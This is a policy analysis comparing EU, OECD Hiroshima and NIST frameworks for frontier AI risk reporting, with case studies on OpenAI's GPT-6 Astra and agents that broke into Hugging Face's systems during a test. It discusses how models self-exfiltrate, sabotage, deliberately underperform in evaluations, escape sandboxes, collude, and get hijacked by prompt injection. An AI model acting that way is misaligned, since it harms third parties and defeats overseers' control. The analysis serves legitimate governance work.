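The relevant Hiroshima questions appear mainly under three themes. On risk identification, question 1 covers how an organisation classifies risks, question 1A covers how it defines the threshold at which a severe risk becomes "unreasonable", and question 2 covers its testing practices. On risk management, question 7 has a table where respondents enter their tools and practices for each stage of a system's life. On governance, question 21 covers which bodies oversee AI risk and who has the final say.

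Several questions combine tick-boxes with free text. According to *Inside AI risk management* by Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo (2026), this lets readers see both how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out. But the descriptions cover an organisation's general practice, so a company with a careful process and a dangerous new model could give the same answers as the year before.

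The governance row shows how loosely the frameworks can match. A Hiroshima respondent can tick "senior management oversight" and describe the arrangement. Under the EU Code, a signatory is presumed to have allocated responsibilities properly if, among other things, an executive who does not also run research or product development monitors systemic risk. Both entries concern responsibility for risk, but only the EU entry addresses whether the person monitoring the risk also runs the work that creates it.

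### Who sets the acceptable level of risk

In all three instruments, the company chooses the level of risk it will accept. The NIST framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", although it states that development and deployment should stop safely where risk is unacceptable, for example because catastrophic risks are present. The Generative AI Profile suggests minimum thresholds for approving a release (GV-1.3-002) and a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk (GV-1.3-007). An organisation that adopts neither can still say that it uses the framework.

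Question 1A of the Hiroshima framework is even more flexible. The OECD accepts thresholds based on capabilities or severity of harm, and an organisation without formal thresholds may describe its decision criteria instead.

The EU Code does not set numerical thresholds either, so two signatories could set their tiers at different levels and reach different conclusions about equally capable models. But it adds a requirement that signatories set measurable tiers, justify them, apply a safety margin and show their full reasoning to the AI Office. The tiers are also on record before release, so a company that raised a tier as a model approached it would have to explain the change in the log.

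A mapper can therefore pair MAP 1.5, question 1A and the Code's acceptance criteria, but should label the relationship "intersects". A signatory's tiers would document its risk tolerance under MAP 1.5 for the systemic risks they cover, and would be a full answer to question 1A. A statement such as "we have a low tolerance for risk" could pass as a record under MAP 1.5 but would fall far short of the EU criteria.

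### Results or descriptions of methods

The EU Model Report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. For each evaluation, the signatory explains the tasks, the scoring, and what it did to bring out the model's full abilities, and compares the scores with human performance where applicable. It also includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, or more if the AI Office asks. Officials can use these samples to check whether a model scored low because it couldn't do the task or because it refused to try.

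The Code lists keeping test data out of training as one sign of a valid evaluation, so that the model has not seen the questions beforehand. During testing, signatories must also reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms, and give it tools like those it will have in use.

The Hiroshima questionnaire covers testing methods and the channels for sharing results. Question 2 has boxes for methods such as internal red teaming, benchmarks and expert judgement. Under question 15A, respondents can link to public documents and indicate that they summarise evaluation results. No question requires scores, but respondents may include them.

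The NIST framework falls between the other two. MEASURE 2.1 covers documenting test sets, metrics and tools, and MEASURE 2.7 covers evaluating security and documenting the evaluation. These records will normally include results, but the organisation keeps the records itself. The results a compliance team prepares for the EU would therefore work well in its NIST records, but its NIST records might not be detailed enough for the AI Office.

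### Outside evaluators

Only the EU Code requires external evaluation, and it allows two exceptions. One is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The other is for a signatory that searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint one. The signatory must then treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

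An evaluator must be independent of the signatory in its finances, operations and management. It also needs expertise in the risk being evaluated, experience of testing models and suitable information security. The signatory gives internal and external evaluation teams enough time, computing power and access, including, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.

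After release, a signatory must continue to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The signatory may not retaliate against researchers who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

The Hiroshima questionnaire has a checkbox for independent third-party red teaming under question 2, with a follow-up on whether any national AI safety or security institute took part. An organisation can leave the box unticked and still have answered the question. Question 2A lists external testing among the kinds of evidence an organisation might describe as a condition for deployment.

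MEASURE 1.3 in the NIST framework refers to internal experts who did not work as front-line developers of the system "and/or" independent assessors. A company can therefore follow it without bringing in outsiders, by asking a different team of its own to run the tests. That is a useful safeguard, but the team would not meet the Code's definition of an independent external evaluator.

### The security standard

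Under the EU chapter, each signatory sets a Security Goal that covers at least non-state outsiders, insiders and any other threats it expects. The non-state outsiders are a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with substantial equipment for attacks but no existing access to the company, who spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation. Insiders include AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems or sabotage its work.

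The Code then lists the measures, mostly for protecting unreleased model parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training, also called weights). They include an internal register of every copy of the parameters, strong encryption, and checks at least every six months on who has access. A company can substitute other measures that achieve the same objective, and it explains the substitution in the Model Report. The Code does not require every company to plan for attacks by hostile governments, so whether a company does so depends on the threats it expects. The commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download, because protecting it would achieve little.

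Question 11 of the Hiroshima questionnaire has boxes for many of the same measures, including encryption, access controls, staff vetting and secure storage of weights. It does not describe an attacker, so two companies could tick identical boxes even if one had prepared for a criminal gang and the other for a careless employee. Several of its lists also include an option for companies whose model or infrastructure provider handles security under contract. NIST's MEASURE 2.7 does not describe an attacker either. The Profile suggests assessing threats such as the theft of model weights (MS-2.7-001) but leaves the level of protection to the organisation, which can take more detailed controls from NIST's separate cybersecurity publications.

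### GPT-6 Astra in the three instruments

OpenAI published its assessment of its GPT-6 Astra model in stages, which makes it a useful test of these differences. On 7 August 2026, the company wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Broadly, this means that Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level.

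OpenAI released the model two days later, having concluded that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It delayed parts of the model's development while strengthening the safeguards, and initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on the day of release, gave the test results in more detail.

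The table shows what the EU Code, which OpenAI has signed, would call for if Astra is on the EU market. That may differ from what OpenAI has filed.

| Part of the finding | EU Code | Hiroshima framework | NIST framework and Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra reached the Critical level | Risk estimate for cyber offence, compared with the company's tiers | Question 1A: the thresholds; examples of models that could pose intolerable risk are optional | MAP 5.1: likelihood and size of the impact; GV-1.3-003: a plan for testing offensive cyber capabilities |
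| Test results | All relevant results, methods and sample outputs | Question 15A: whether public documents summarise results, with links | MEASURE 2.7: documented evaluation |
| Outside tests | Evaluators' reports, and why the company chose them | Question 2: whether third parties carried out red teaming | MEASURE 1.3: independent assessors or other internal experts |
| Safeguards | Every safety mitigation and its limits; security measures | Questions 7 and 11: general practices | MANAGE 1.3: documented response |
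| Decision to release | Detailed justification, safety margin, conditions that would invalidate it | Question 2A: how the organisation usually decides | MANAGE 1.1: decision on whether to proceed |
| Remaining risk | Estimates with the safeguards in place and with the model's full abilities brought out | No question about a particular model | MANAGE 1.4: documented residual risks |

None of the three instruments would have required OpenAI's public statement on 1 September, which the company issued under its own policy. The EU Code would have required OpenAI to report the finding to the AI Office in its Model Report, due at release. If the AI Office had agreed to a delay, OpenAI could have submitted an interim report and completed it by 24 September, 15 business days after release. Publishing a summary is a separate duty that applies only under certain conditions.

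A Model Report could link to the system card and reuse much of its material. The card includes results on several benchmarks, comparisons with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol model, and tests of safeguards. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one set of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The card also contains warnings about the evidence. Astra had a perfect score on a public benchmark, but OpenAI thought the model might have seen some of the material in training, so the company built a second test from more recently disclosed flaws.

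The Code would require more disclosure in other areas. OpenAI withheld product names and technical details from the card to protect systems that might still have the flaws. The Code allows redactions in a Model Report only where national security law requires them, and the report must include sample outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office would therefore receive information that would be dangerous to publish, so the Code provides for a secure channel.

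Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one set, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's internal experts did see the model succeed against hardened software. The tests used different targets and conditions, so both findings are compatible with the Critical label, but an official who saw only the label would not know that the results differed. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning, noted that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. In a Model Report, OpenAI would have to describe the time and access it gave the institute, or have the institute tell the AI Office directly.

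The Code also requires forward-looking information that a public announcement can leave out. A safety framework must include at least one risk tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI would have to define a higher cyber level if Critical is the top one in the framework it uses for the EU. OpenAI first treated a model as High, the level below Critical, in February 2026. If it uses the same levels for the EU, its framework should also have given the AI Office an estimate of when a model would go beyond High. Officials could now compare that estimate with the seven months it took.

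OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported a less prominent finding, that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This closely matches one of the Code's examples of wider changes to report, a chain of thought (a model's written reasoning before it answers) that people find less legible. No Hiroshima question or NIST subcategory specifically covers such a change.

The Hiroshima reporting framework would have captured the least. A report that OpenAI filed in August could have described the Critical threshold in full without mentioning that a model was about to cross it.

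Under the NIST framework, the company would have kept its own records of the finding, the response and the residual risk.

### AI agents

Version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire treats agentic AI more directly than either of the other instruments. Question 14 covers whether an organisation develops or deploys agentic systems, which it describes as systems that can "autonomously plan/act or use tools". Those that do can then choose from four kinds of control:

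- limits on what an agent may do, such as permitted tools or a sandbox (an isolated environment);
- human oversight, including approval for sensitive actions and ways to interrupt the agent;
- monitoring, including monitoring of several agents working together;
- logs of the agent's actions.

Organisations can also tick "not currently implemented". Other questions cover agents where relevant. Question 1A covers how an organisation considers agents when it sets thresholds, question 2 covers the risks from interactions among agents, and question 13 covers emergency controls such as withdrawing an agent's authority to act.

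The questionnaire defines agentic AI in two ways, which could affect the answers. An OECD endnote to question 14 describes it as generally consisting of several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods. A single assistant that can search the web would count as agentic under the wording of the question but probably not under the endnote. In *Governing agentic AI*, Russo and Choi (2026) found that 26 of 31 reporting organisations build or deploy agents, but only eight described risk assessments of the whole system around the model.

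The EU Code has no section on agents, but its general rules cover much of the subject.

| Subject | Hiroshima version 2.0 | EU Code | NIST framework and Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks specific to agents | Questions 1A, 2 and 7A | Sources of risk include autonomy, long-term planning and use of tools; tests must match the expected tool access | No specific provision; the Profile lists autonomous agents among security threats |
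| Interactions among agents | Question 2, with a follow-up on monitoring | Sources of risk include collusion and conflict between AI systems | No specific provision |
| Limits on what an agent can do | Question 14A | Sandboxes or an equivalent, to stop a model from copying itself out | No specific provision |
| Stopping an agent | Questions 13 and 14A | Loss of control is a risk that every signatory must assess; no particular mechanism | MANAGE 2.4: mechanisms to override or deactivate a system |

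The Code's examples of safety mitigations explicitly mention agents and include identifiers for models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents among agents. Signatories may choose these or other mitigations. They must test what their models could do as agents, but the Code lets them decide which of the controls in question 14A to use. Hiroshima respondents must indicate their controls but need not show that they work.

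The timing also matters, as OpenAI's system card for Astra shows. On 29 September the company added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. The Code would require an updated Model Report for such a product if it materially undermined the original case for release, for example if running agents continuously made the model's cyber abilities easier to misuse. OpenAI's answer to question 14 would have been "yes" both before and after the launch.

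The Code concerns the model's provider, not a firm that builds an agent on someone else's model. For such agents, the voluntary NIST and G7 frameworks cover matters that the Code leaves to the rest of the AI Act.

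## Reporting incidents

An incident report covers something that has already gone wrong or nearly did, whereas a Model Report covers what could go wrong with a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguished information sharing from incident reporting in its slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, while incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated public body. The EU Code commits signatories to formal notification. The Hiroshima questionnaire and the NIST framework mainly concern information sharing and internal procedures, even where they use the word "reporting".

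### The EU Code's serious-incident commitment

Commitment 9 applies to models with systemic risk. It relies on the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
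- an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

All of these are harms that have occurred. The deadlines in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also cover serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the copying of model weights by an intruder or by the model itself. A breach can be serious without causing any harm on the Act's list. Because the Code's glossary gives the Act's definition priority over competing readings, a signatory could argue that it need not report a breach that caused no further harm. The Code's specific deadline for breaches would make that argument awkward, but the Act's definition allows it.

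Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is also not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require reporting. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance covers a similar duty for high-risk systems in Article 73, but not Article 55.

The deadline for the first report depends on the result of the incident:

| Result | First report due within |
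|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting deadline is counted from the day the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, not from the day of the incident. The signatory must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm. Only exceptional circumstances excuse a late report.

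Suppose an attacker uses a model to break into a bank on 1 March. The bank announces the breach on 10 March, and the developer finds the attacker's activity in its own logs on 18 March. The developer's first report is due by 23 March, 22 days after the break-in. A developer with poor monitoring may therefore have longer to report than one that notices at once, although the Code also commits signatories to look for incidents in outside sources.

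The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, and the evidence that it was involved. It also covers the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. If the company doesn't yet have some of this information, it notes what is missing. The root cause and any related patterns found through monitoring can come later.

While the incident is unresolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. In the bank example, the first update would be due by 20 April. The incident is resolved once the company has repaired the harm where possible and has assessed and reduced the related systemic risks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution, so if the company resolved the incident on 1 May, the report would be due by 30 June. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

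The reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. Commitment 9 does not require the company to tell the victims or the public. The Commission does not consider reporting an incident an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal cautions that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

The Code doesn't require a separate report for a near miss, which it defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Data on near misses reaches the AI Office only if the company can reasonably connect it to a serious incident that it reports.

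### Incidents in the Hiroshima questionnaire and the NIST framework

The Hiroshima questionnaire has no form for notifying anyone of an incident. The reporting channels an organisation describes under question 3 may never have handled an incident. An organisation could mention a particular incident in a free-text answer, but the OECD would publish that answer in a yearly report, possibly many months after the event.

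The OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents can be confused with the Hiroshima reporting framework, but the two are separate, as is the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the Commission aims to align with the OECD's incident work wherever possible, but this doesn't make a Hiroshima report an incident report.

The NIST framework spreads the subject over several subcategories:

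- GOVERN 4.3 covers practices that enable testing, the identification of incidents and information sharing.
- GOVERN 6.2 covers contingency plans for failures in high-risk data or systems from third parties.
- MANAGE 4.1 includes incident response and recovery in the plans for monitoring a system after deployment.
- MANAGE 4.3 covers communication about incidents and the records of how the organisation responded.

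MANAGE 4.3 does not define "incident" or "error", so an organisation can apply the terms to anything from a wrong answer to a fatal accident. The Generative AI Profile suggests that organisations track near-misses (MG-4.3-002) and report incidents where the law requires it (MG-4.3-003). Neither action creates a new recipient or deadline for reports.

### The October 2026 practices for training and evaluation

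American guidance became much more specific on 16 October 2026, when NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

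The agencies define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The relevant measures are those that set the limits of the task or keep it under human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. An agent can cause a control incident entirely within its developer's own network, without affecting any outside party.

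A *control near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident under existing federal law, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, for example if an agent breaks into another company's server without instructions. But an unauthorised payment or an uninstructed message to an outsider can be a control incident without any attack on a computer.

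Three practices concern reporting. According to The National Law Review, developers should:

- notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with them;
- meet their legal reporting obligations, including those to CISA and law enforcement, and then voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to NIST's AI centre and the NSA;
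- share information with the public when and where required.

The voluntary reports should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as list the compromised systems. The National Law Review's account mentions no fixed deadline for them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that public disclosure should come "as early as feasible", where appropriate. The agencies list severity scoring as future work. Their guidance creates no legal duty, though some US states have their own incident laws.

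In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion of attacks a blind spot. When a hidden instruction on a web page hijacks an agent (a prompt injection), the agencies treat the agent's resulting actions as instructed. He also objects that the practices are aimed at laboratories, although by his count about half of the incidents that four laboratories disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. His company sells security services to such parties, but the agencies also describe laboratories as the audience.

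Excluding hijacked agents makes sense for a definition meant to identify failures of control, because hijacking has a different cause and needs a different remedy. However, two events that do the same damage can then fall under different reporting practices.

The practices cross-reference NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, so anyone starting from MANAGE 4.3 in the AI Risk Management Framework will need to make the connection themselves. The closest match is the practice on notifying affected parties.

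### NIST's plan to revise its general incident guidance

NIST also has a general guide to incident response, Special Publication 800-61, now in its third revision (2025). Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, describes it as guidance on cybersecurity incidents for every organisation's response team. It can cover attacks on AI systems, but much of the harm these systems can do involves no attack.

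The planned revision follows the workshop of 14 May 2026, which had more than 400 participants. NIST Internal Report 8621 summarises the workshop and the next steps. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering two parts:

- Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems.
- A possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

Part A would stay close to the existing cybersecurity definition, while Part B would bring NIST's guidance closer to the EU definition, since a malfunction that injures someone would be an incident even if every system were secure. The two are at different stages, because NIST has only described Part B as possible. MeriTalk reports no deadlines for any of the documents.

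Participants also identified practical gaps that affect all three regimes. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, they recommended common formats for incident reports and consistent terms for classifying incidents. They found that incidents are hard to reproduce because AI systems may respond differently under similar conditions, and that vendors may hold the records a customer needs. A downstream company that knows a system caused harm may be unable to show how the model contributed, and the model's provider may have the logs but not know about the harm. The EU Code's reporting channels for downstream companies and users could help close this gap.

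NIST also plans to consider updating its guides on log management (SP 800-92) and information sharing (SP 800-150). A revised SP 800-61 would still be guidance. Proposals for new federal bodies and duties are before Congress. One Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

### How the definitions compare

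Five hypothetical events show where the definitions differ. The answers under the EU Code apply to models with systemic risk that are on the EU market.

| Event | EU serious incident | US cybersecurity incident | US control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent under test breaks into another company's server without instructions | Yes, if the breach is serious | Yes | Yes |
| An attacker hijacks an agent, which seriously damages a factory | Yes | Yes | No |
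| An agent gets out of its test environment but does no harm | Near miss, if serious harm was possible | Probably, as a breach of security policy | Yes |
| A firewall stops an agent that tries to get out | Near miss at most | Possibly, as an imminent threat to security policy | Near-miss |
| A chatbot's advice leads to a user's serious injury | Yes | No | No |

In the EU, a "near miss" is an event that nearly caused serious harm, while in the American practices it is one that nearly caused a loss of control. An agent's harmless escape is therefore a full control incident under the American practices but only a near miss in the EU. A company that copied its American near-miss log into an EU report could include events that the EU would not count and omit others that it would.

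The EU definition is also wider because it covers serious incidents whatever their cause. A model can contribute to one by following a user's instructions exactly, as when a customer uses it for a cyberattack. The American practices leave that case to ordinary cybersecurity rules.

| | EU Code, Commitment 9 | Hiroshima framework, question 3 | NIST framework, MANAGE 4.3 | October 2026 practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
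| **Definition** | Serious harm under the Act; the Code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | The organisation reports on its channels for risks, incidents and vulnerabilities | "Incidents and errors", undefined | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise controls; near-misses separately |
| **Trigger** | Awareness or reasonable suspicion that the model was involved | The reporting cycle, not an event | Any incident or error that the organisation identifies | A control incident or near-miss |
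| **Deadline** | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days for the first report | Yearly | None | No fixed number of days for voluntary reports |
| **Recipient** | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | OECD, which publishes the answers | Relevant people, including affected communities | Affected parties; authorities where the law requires; NIST and NSA voluntarily |
| **Publicity** | Not required | Public description of practices | Left to the organisation | Where appropriate, as early as feasible |

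### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage, except where the table names another source.

| Date | Event | Who received the information |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | The incident begins, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* | No one outside |
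| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face takes place | No one outside |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents had probably carried it out | OpenAI |
| By 31 July | OpenAI briefs the European Commission and discloses its role, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* | The Commission, then the public |
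| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, publish reports | The public |

The two starting dates may mark different stages of the same event. In an EU report, OpenAI would give the start and end dates, or its best approximations of them.

OpenAI's finding of 20 July would meet the Code's test of a reasonably likely suspicion. The first report was due by 25 July if the event was a serious cybersecurity breach, or by 4 August if it was serious harm to property. Both deadlines would be earlier if OpenAI had reason to suspect its agents before 20 July. The duties already applied in July, but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

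The severity is also debatable. An intrusion into another company's live systems is plainly a breach, but Hardwareluxx reports that this one did not affect other customers' models, datasets or packages, which could weaken a claim of serious harm to property. This point matters less under the Code's separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches.

#### Does the AI Act cover tests before release?

A harder question is whether an incident in testing falls under the Act at all. The Act's exclusion for research and development before release also covers testing, though not testing in real-world conditions. The answer depends largely on the model:

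- **A model already on the EU market.** The provider's duties apply to the model, and an internal test doesn't suspend them. An incident during the test would be reportable if it was serious.
- **A new version of a marketed model.** The Commission usually counts this as part of the original model's lifecycle, and Commitment 9 covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". This case is probably covered.
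- **A new model that has never been on the market.** The exclusion is strongest here. The Code's methods for tracking incidents also come largely from its measure on monitoring models after release.

According to Hardwareluxx, which cites Euronews, a Commission official reads the Act more broadly in the last of these cases, arguing that it could apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. On this reading, the testing exclusion no longer protects the provider after the break-out. Legal experts doubted that the Act applied, and *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers contest its reach. The official's reading would cover outsiders harmed by an escaped agent, but the Act defines the models it regulates by their placement on the market, and an accidental escape is hard to describe as placement.

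Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. This gap is serious for frontier developers because tests often involve unreleased models with fewer safeguards, and signing the Code doesn't clearly close it. A signatory could still report voluntarily, and early notice would give the AI Office more information than waiting for a court to settle whether reporting is required.

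The other regimes are easier to apply. The Hiroshima framework created no duty to notify anyone about this event. If OpenAI was following MANAGE 4.3, that subcategory called for it to tell Hugging Face and other affected people, but set no deadline. The October practices did not exist in July. If they had, the event would have met their definition of a control incident, provided that no one had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face. The practices would then have called for OpenAI to notify Hugging Face, make any legally required reports, and report voluntarily to NIST and the NSA. The definition covers incidents during development and evaluation, so it would not have mattered whether the model was on the market.

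#### What the public record shows

According to The Indian Express, Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents bilaterally before the incidents became public. Anthropic had disclosed a day earlier that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. In OpenAI's case, the officials must have meant before its role became public, because Hugging Face had disclosed the attack two weeks before.

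OpenAI's briefing may not count as a report under Commitment 9. The officials did not say when OpenAI briefed them or whether it had submitted the seven kinds of information that a first report needs. They expected more information and had not decided whether to follow up formally. The public record therefore shows that the Commission knew about the Hugging Face incident, but not that OpenAI filed a formal report on it or met a deadline.

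The record on other OpenAI incidents is clearer. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI about a different case, in which thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German website to exchange messages between 11 May and 2 July. The Commission's spokesman did not say when the report arrived, so it is unclear how quickly OpenAI filed it. In another case, known as RubyGems, a spokesman told Euractiv that the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal incident report. The AI Office can therefore learn about an incident without a formal report. The absence of a report does not by itself prove a breach, because the duty to report depends on the severity of the incident and the status of the model.

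OpenAI has decided to develop criteria for when and how to disclose such incidents, according to Infobae. Company criteria could help with cases that the Act leaves unclear, but they would not replace the Code's deadlines.

The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for detailed information about their incidents, separately from its wider information requests of August 2026. Hardwareluxx, again citing Euronews, reports that the Commission considered their voluntary accounts insufficient. At the time of that report, the Commission had found no breach of the Act and imposed no penalty.

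## Who reads the reports and who checks them

The European Commission could press OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail because the AI Act gives it powers over model providers. The OECD can ask a company for more material, but its only sanction is to take the company off a list. NIST receives no reports. Companies know this, and know who will read their reports, when they write them.

### Where each document goes

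| | Hiroshima framework | EU regime | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reader | Anyone | The AI Office; downstream providers for part of the model documentation | The organisation's own staff |
| What the public sees | The whole report | The training-content summary; shortened safety documents in some cases | Whatever the organisation decides to publish |
| Sensitive material | The organisation leaves it out | The organisation includes it, and the authorities must keep it confidential | The organisation keeps it |
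| Who checks | The OECD Secretariat, for completeness | The AI Office, including for substance | Nobody |
| Heaviest sanction | Removal from the OECD's list | A fine, or an order to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |

The OECD publishes every Hiroshima report in full, under the name of the organisation that submitted it. Under the EU Code, the AI Office may hold a detailed account of a model's risks while the public sees a short summary or nothing. Signatories publish shortened versions of their safety framework and Model Reports only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they are the first to judge whether it is. They can remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't need to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

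Customers can ask for a company's NIST records in a contract, but other outsiders usually see only the company's claim that it uses the framework.

### What companies leave out

Suppose testers find a phrasing that gets past a model's safeguards in 12 of 100 attempts. In a Model Report, the developer would describe the test, the result and the limits of the safeguard. Its NIST records might contain the exact phrasing, because the engineers need it. In a Hiroshima report, the developer could write that it tests its models against misuse and fixes the weaknesses it finds. A developer whose safeguards failed once in 1,000 attempts could truthfully write the same thing.

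Some of this loss is reasonable, since publishing a working attack helps attackers. But the developer could publish the failure rate without the wording of the attack, and nothing in the Hiroshima framework pushes it to.

Trade secrets have a similar effect, because the OECD's rules say respondents should leave them out. Companies that sell to other businesses are especially likely to hold information they don't publish. *Shaping trustworthy AI*, the OECD's early analysis of the first 19 reports, found that consumer-facing companies often published model cards and similar documents, while business suppliers often shared such information privately with clients. Disclosure about training data was inconsistent, especially among business suppliers. A thin Hiroshima report from a business supplier may therefore be a poor guide to what its customers receive.

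Public reports also attract promotional writing. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), reviewed 24 first-round reports under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). It found that some smaller developers mixed substance with advertising and used their reports to show off their compliance expertise.

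Companies can also publicise their participation. On 29 May 2026, the day after version 2.0 opened, the Canadian software company OpenText (2026) announced in a press release that it had joined the framework. At that point the OECD listed it among the organisations that had pledged to report. The release describes the framework as a place where "organizations demonstrate alignment" with the G7 code, and also promotes the company's data products. Under the OECD's rules, however, a listing is neither an endorsement of an organisation's practices nor a certificate that it complies with the Code of Conduct.

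Large developers can also control what readers see through links. About a third of the 24 reports relied heavily on links to outside material, and Bogen and colleagues found that some developers gave links instead of answers. They suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny may write less in the report itself, even though they have the staff to write more, and direct readers to documents they manage themselves. If a company later edits a linked page, later readers can't tell what the original answer was.

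### Who checks, and with what powers

The OECD Secretariat checks that the organisation is based in an eligible place, that it has answered every question and that its links work. It "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The organisation attests that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. "Not applicable" counts as an answer, and in the first round TELUS Digital, a Canadian firm, marked several sections that way because it did not deploy advanced AI systems.

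The rules still allow the OECD to remove a company over substance. Apart from missing the yearly deadline, an organisation can lose its listing if it:

- turns out not to be based in an eligible jurisdiction;
- does not respond in time to a request for a complementary submission;
- has acted in a way that does not match its report, or has knowingly given inaccurate information.

The Secretariat doesn't look for false statements, so the last rule depends on a journalist, a competitor or an employee finding one. The same rules apply to both versions of the questionnaire.

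The AI Office has much stronger tools. It can require documents and information from a model provider under Article 91 of the Act. If the information is insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission can then request that the provider comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can also fine a provider for breaking the rules, ignoring an information request, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model. The maximum is the same as for the training summary, with the 3% limit replacing the €15 million one when worldwide annual turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

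Edwin Weijdema of Veeam, a data-protection software company, told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance could hurt more than a single fine.

The power to evaluate models helps with a weakness in the EU Code, which lets signatories define their own risk tiers. Two Model Reports may therefore use different scales, so officials can't rank the models by comparing the documents. They could rank them by running the same test on both. *EU-Kommission* (2026), a summary of Heise's reporting in the German trade publication etailment, reports that the Commission is building secure test environments for this kind of work and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

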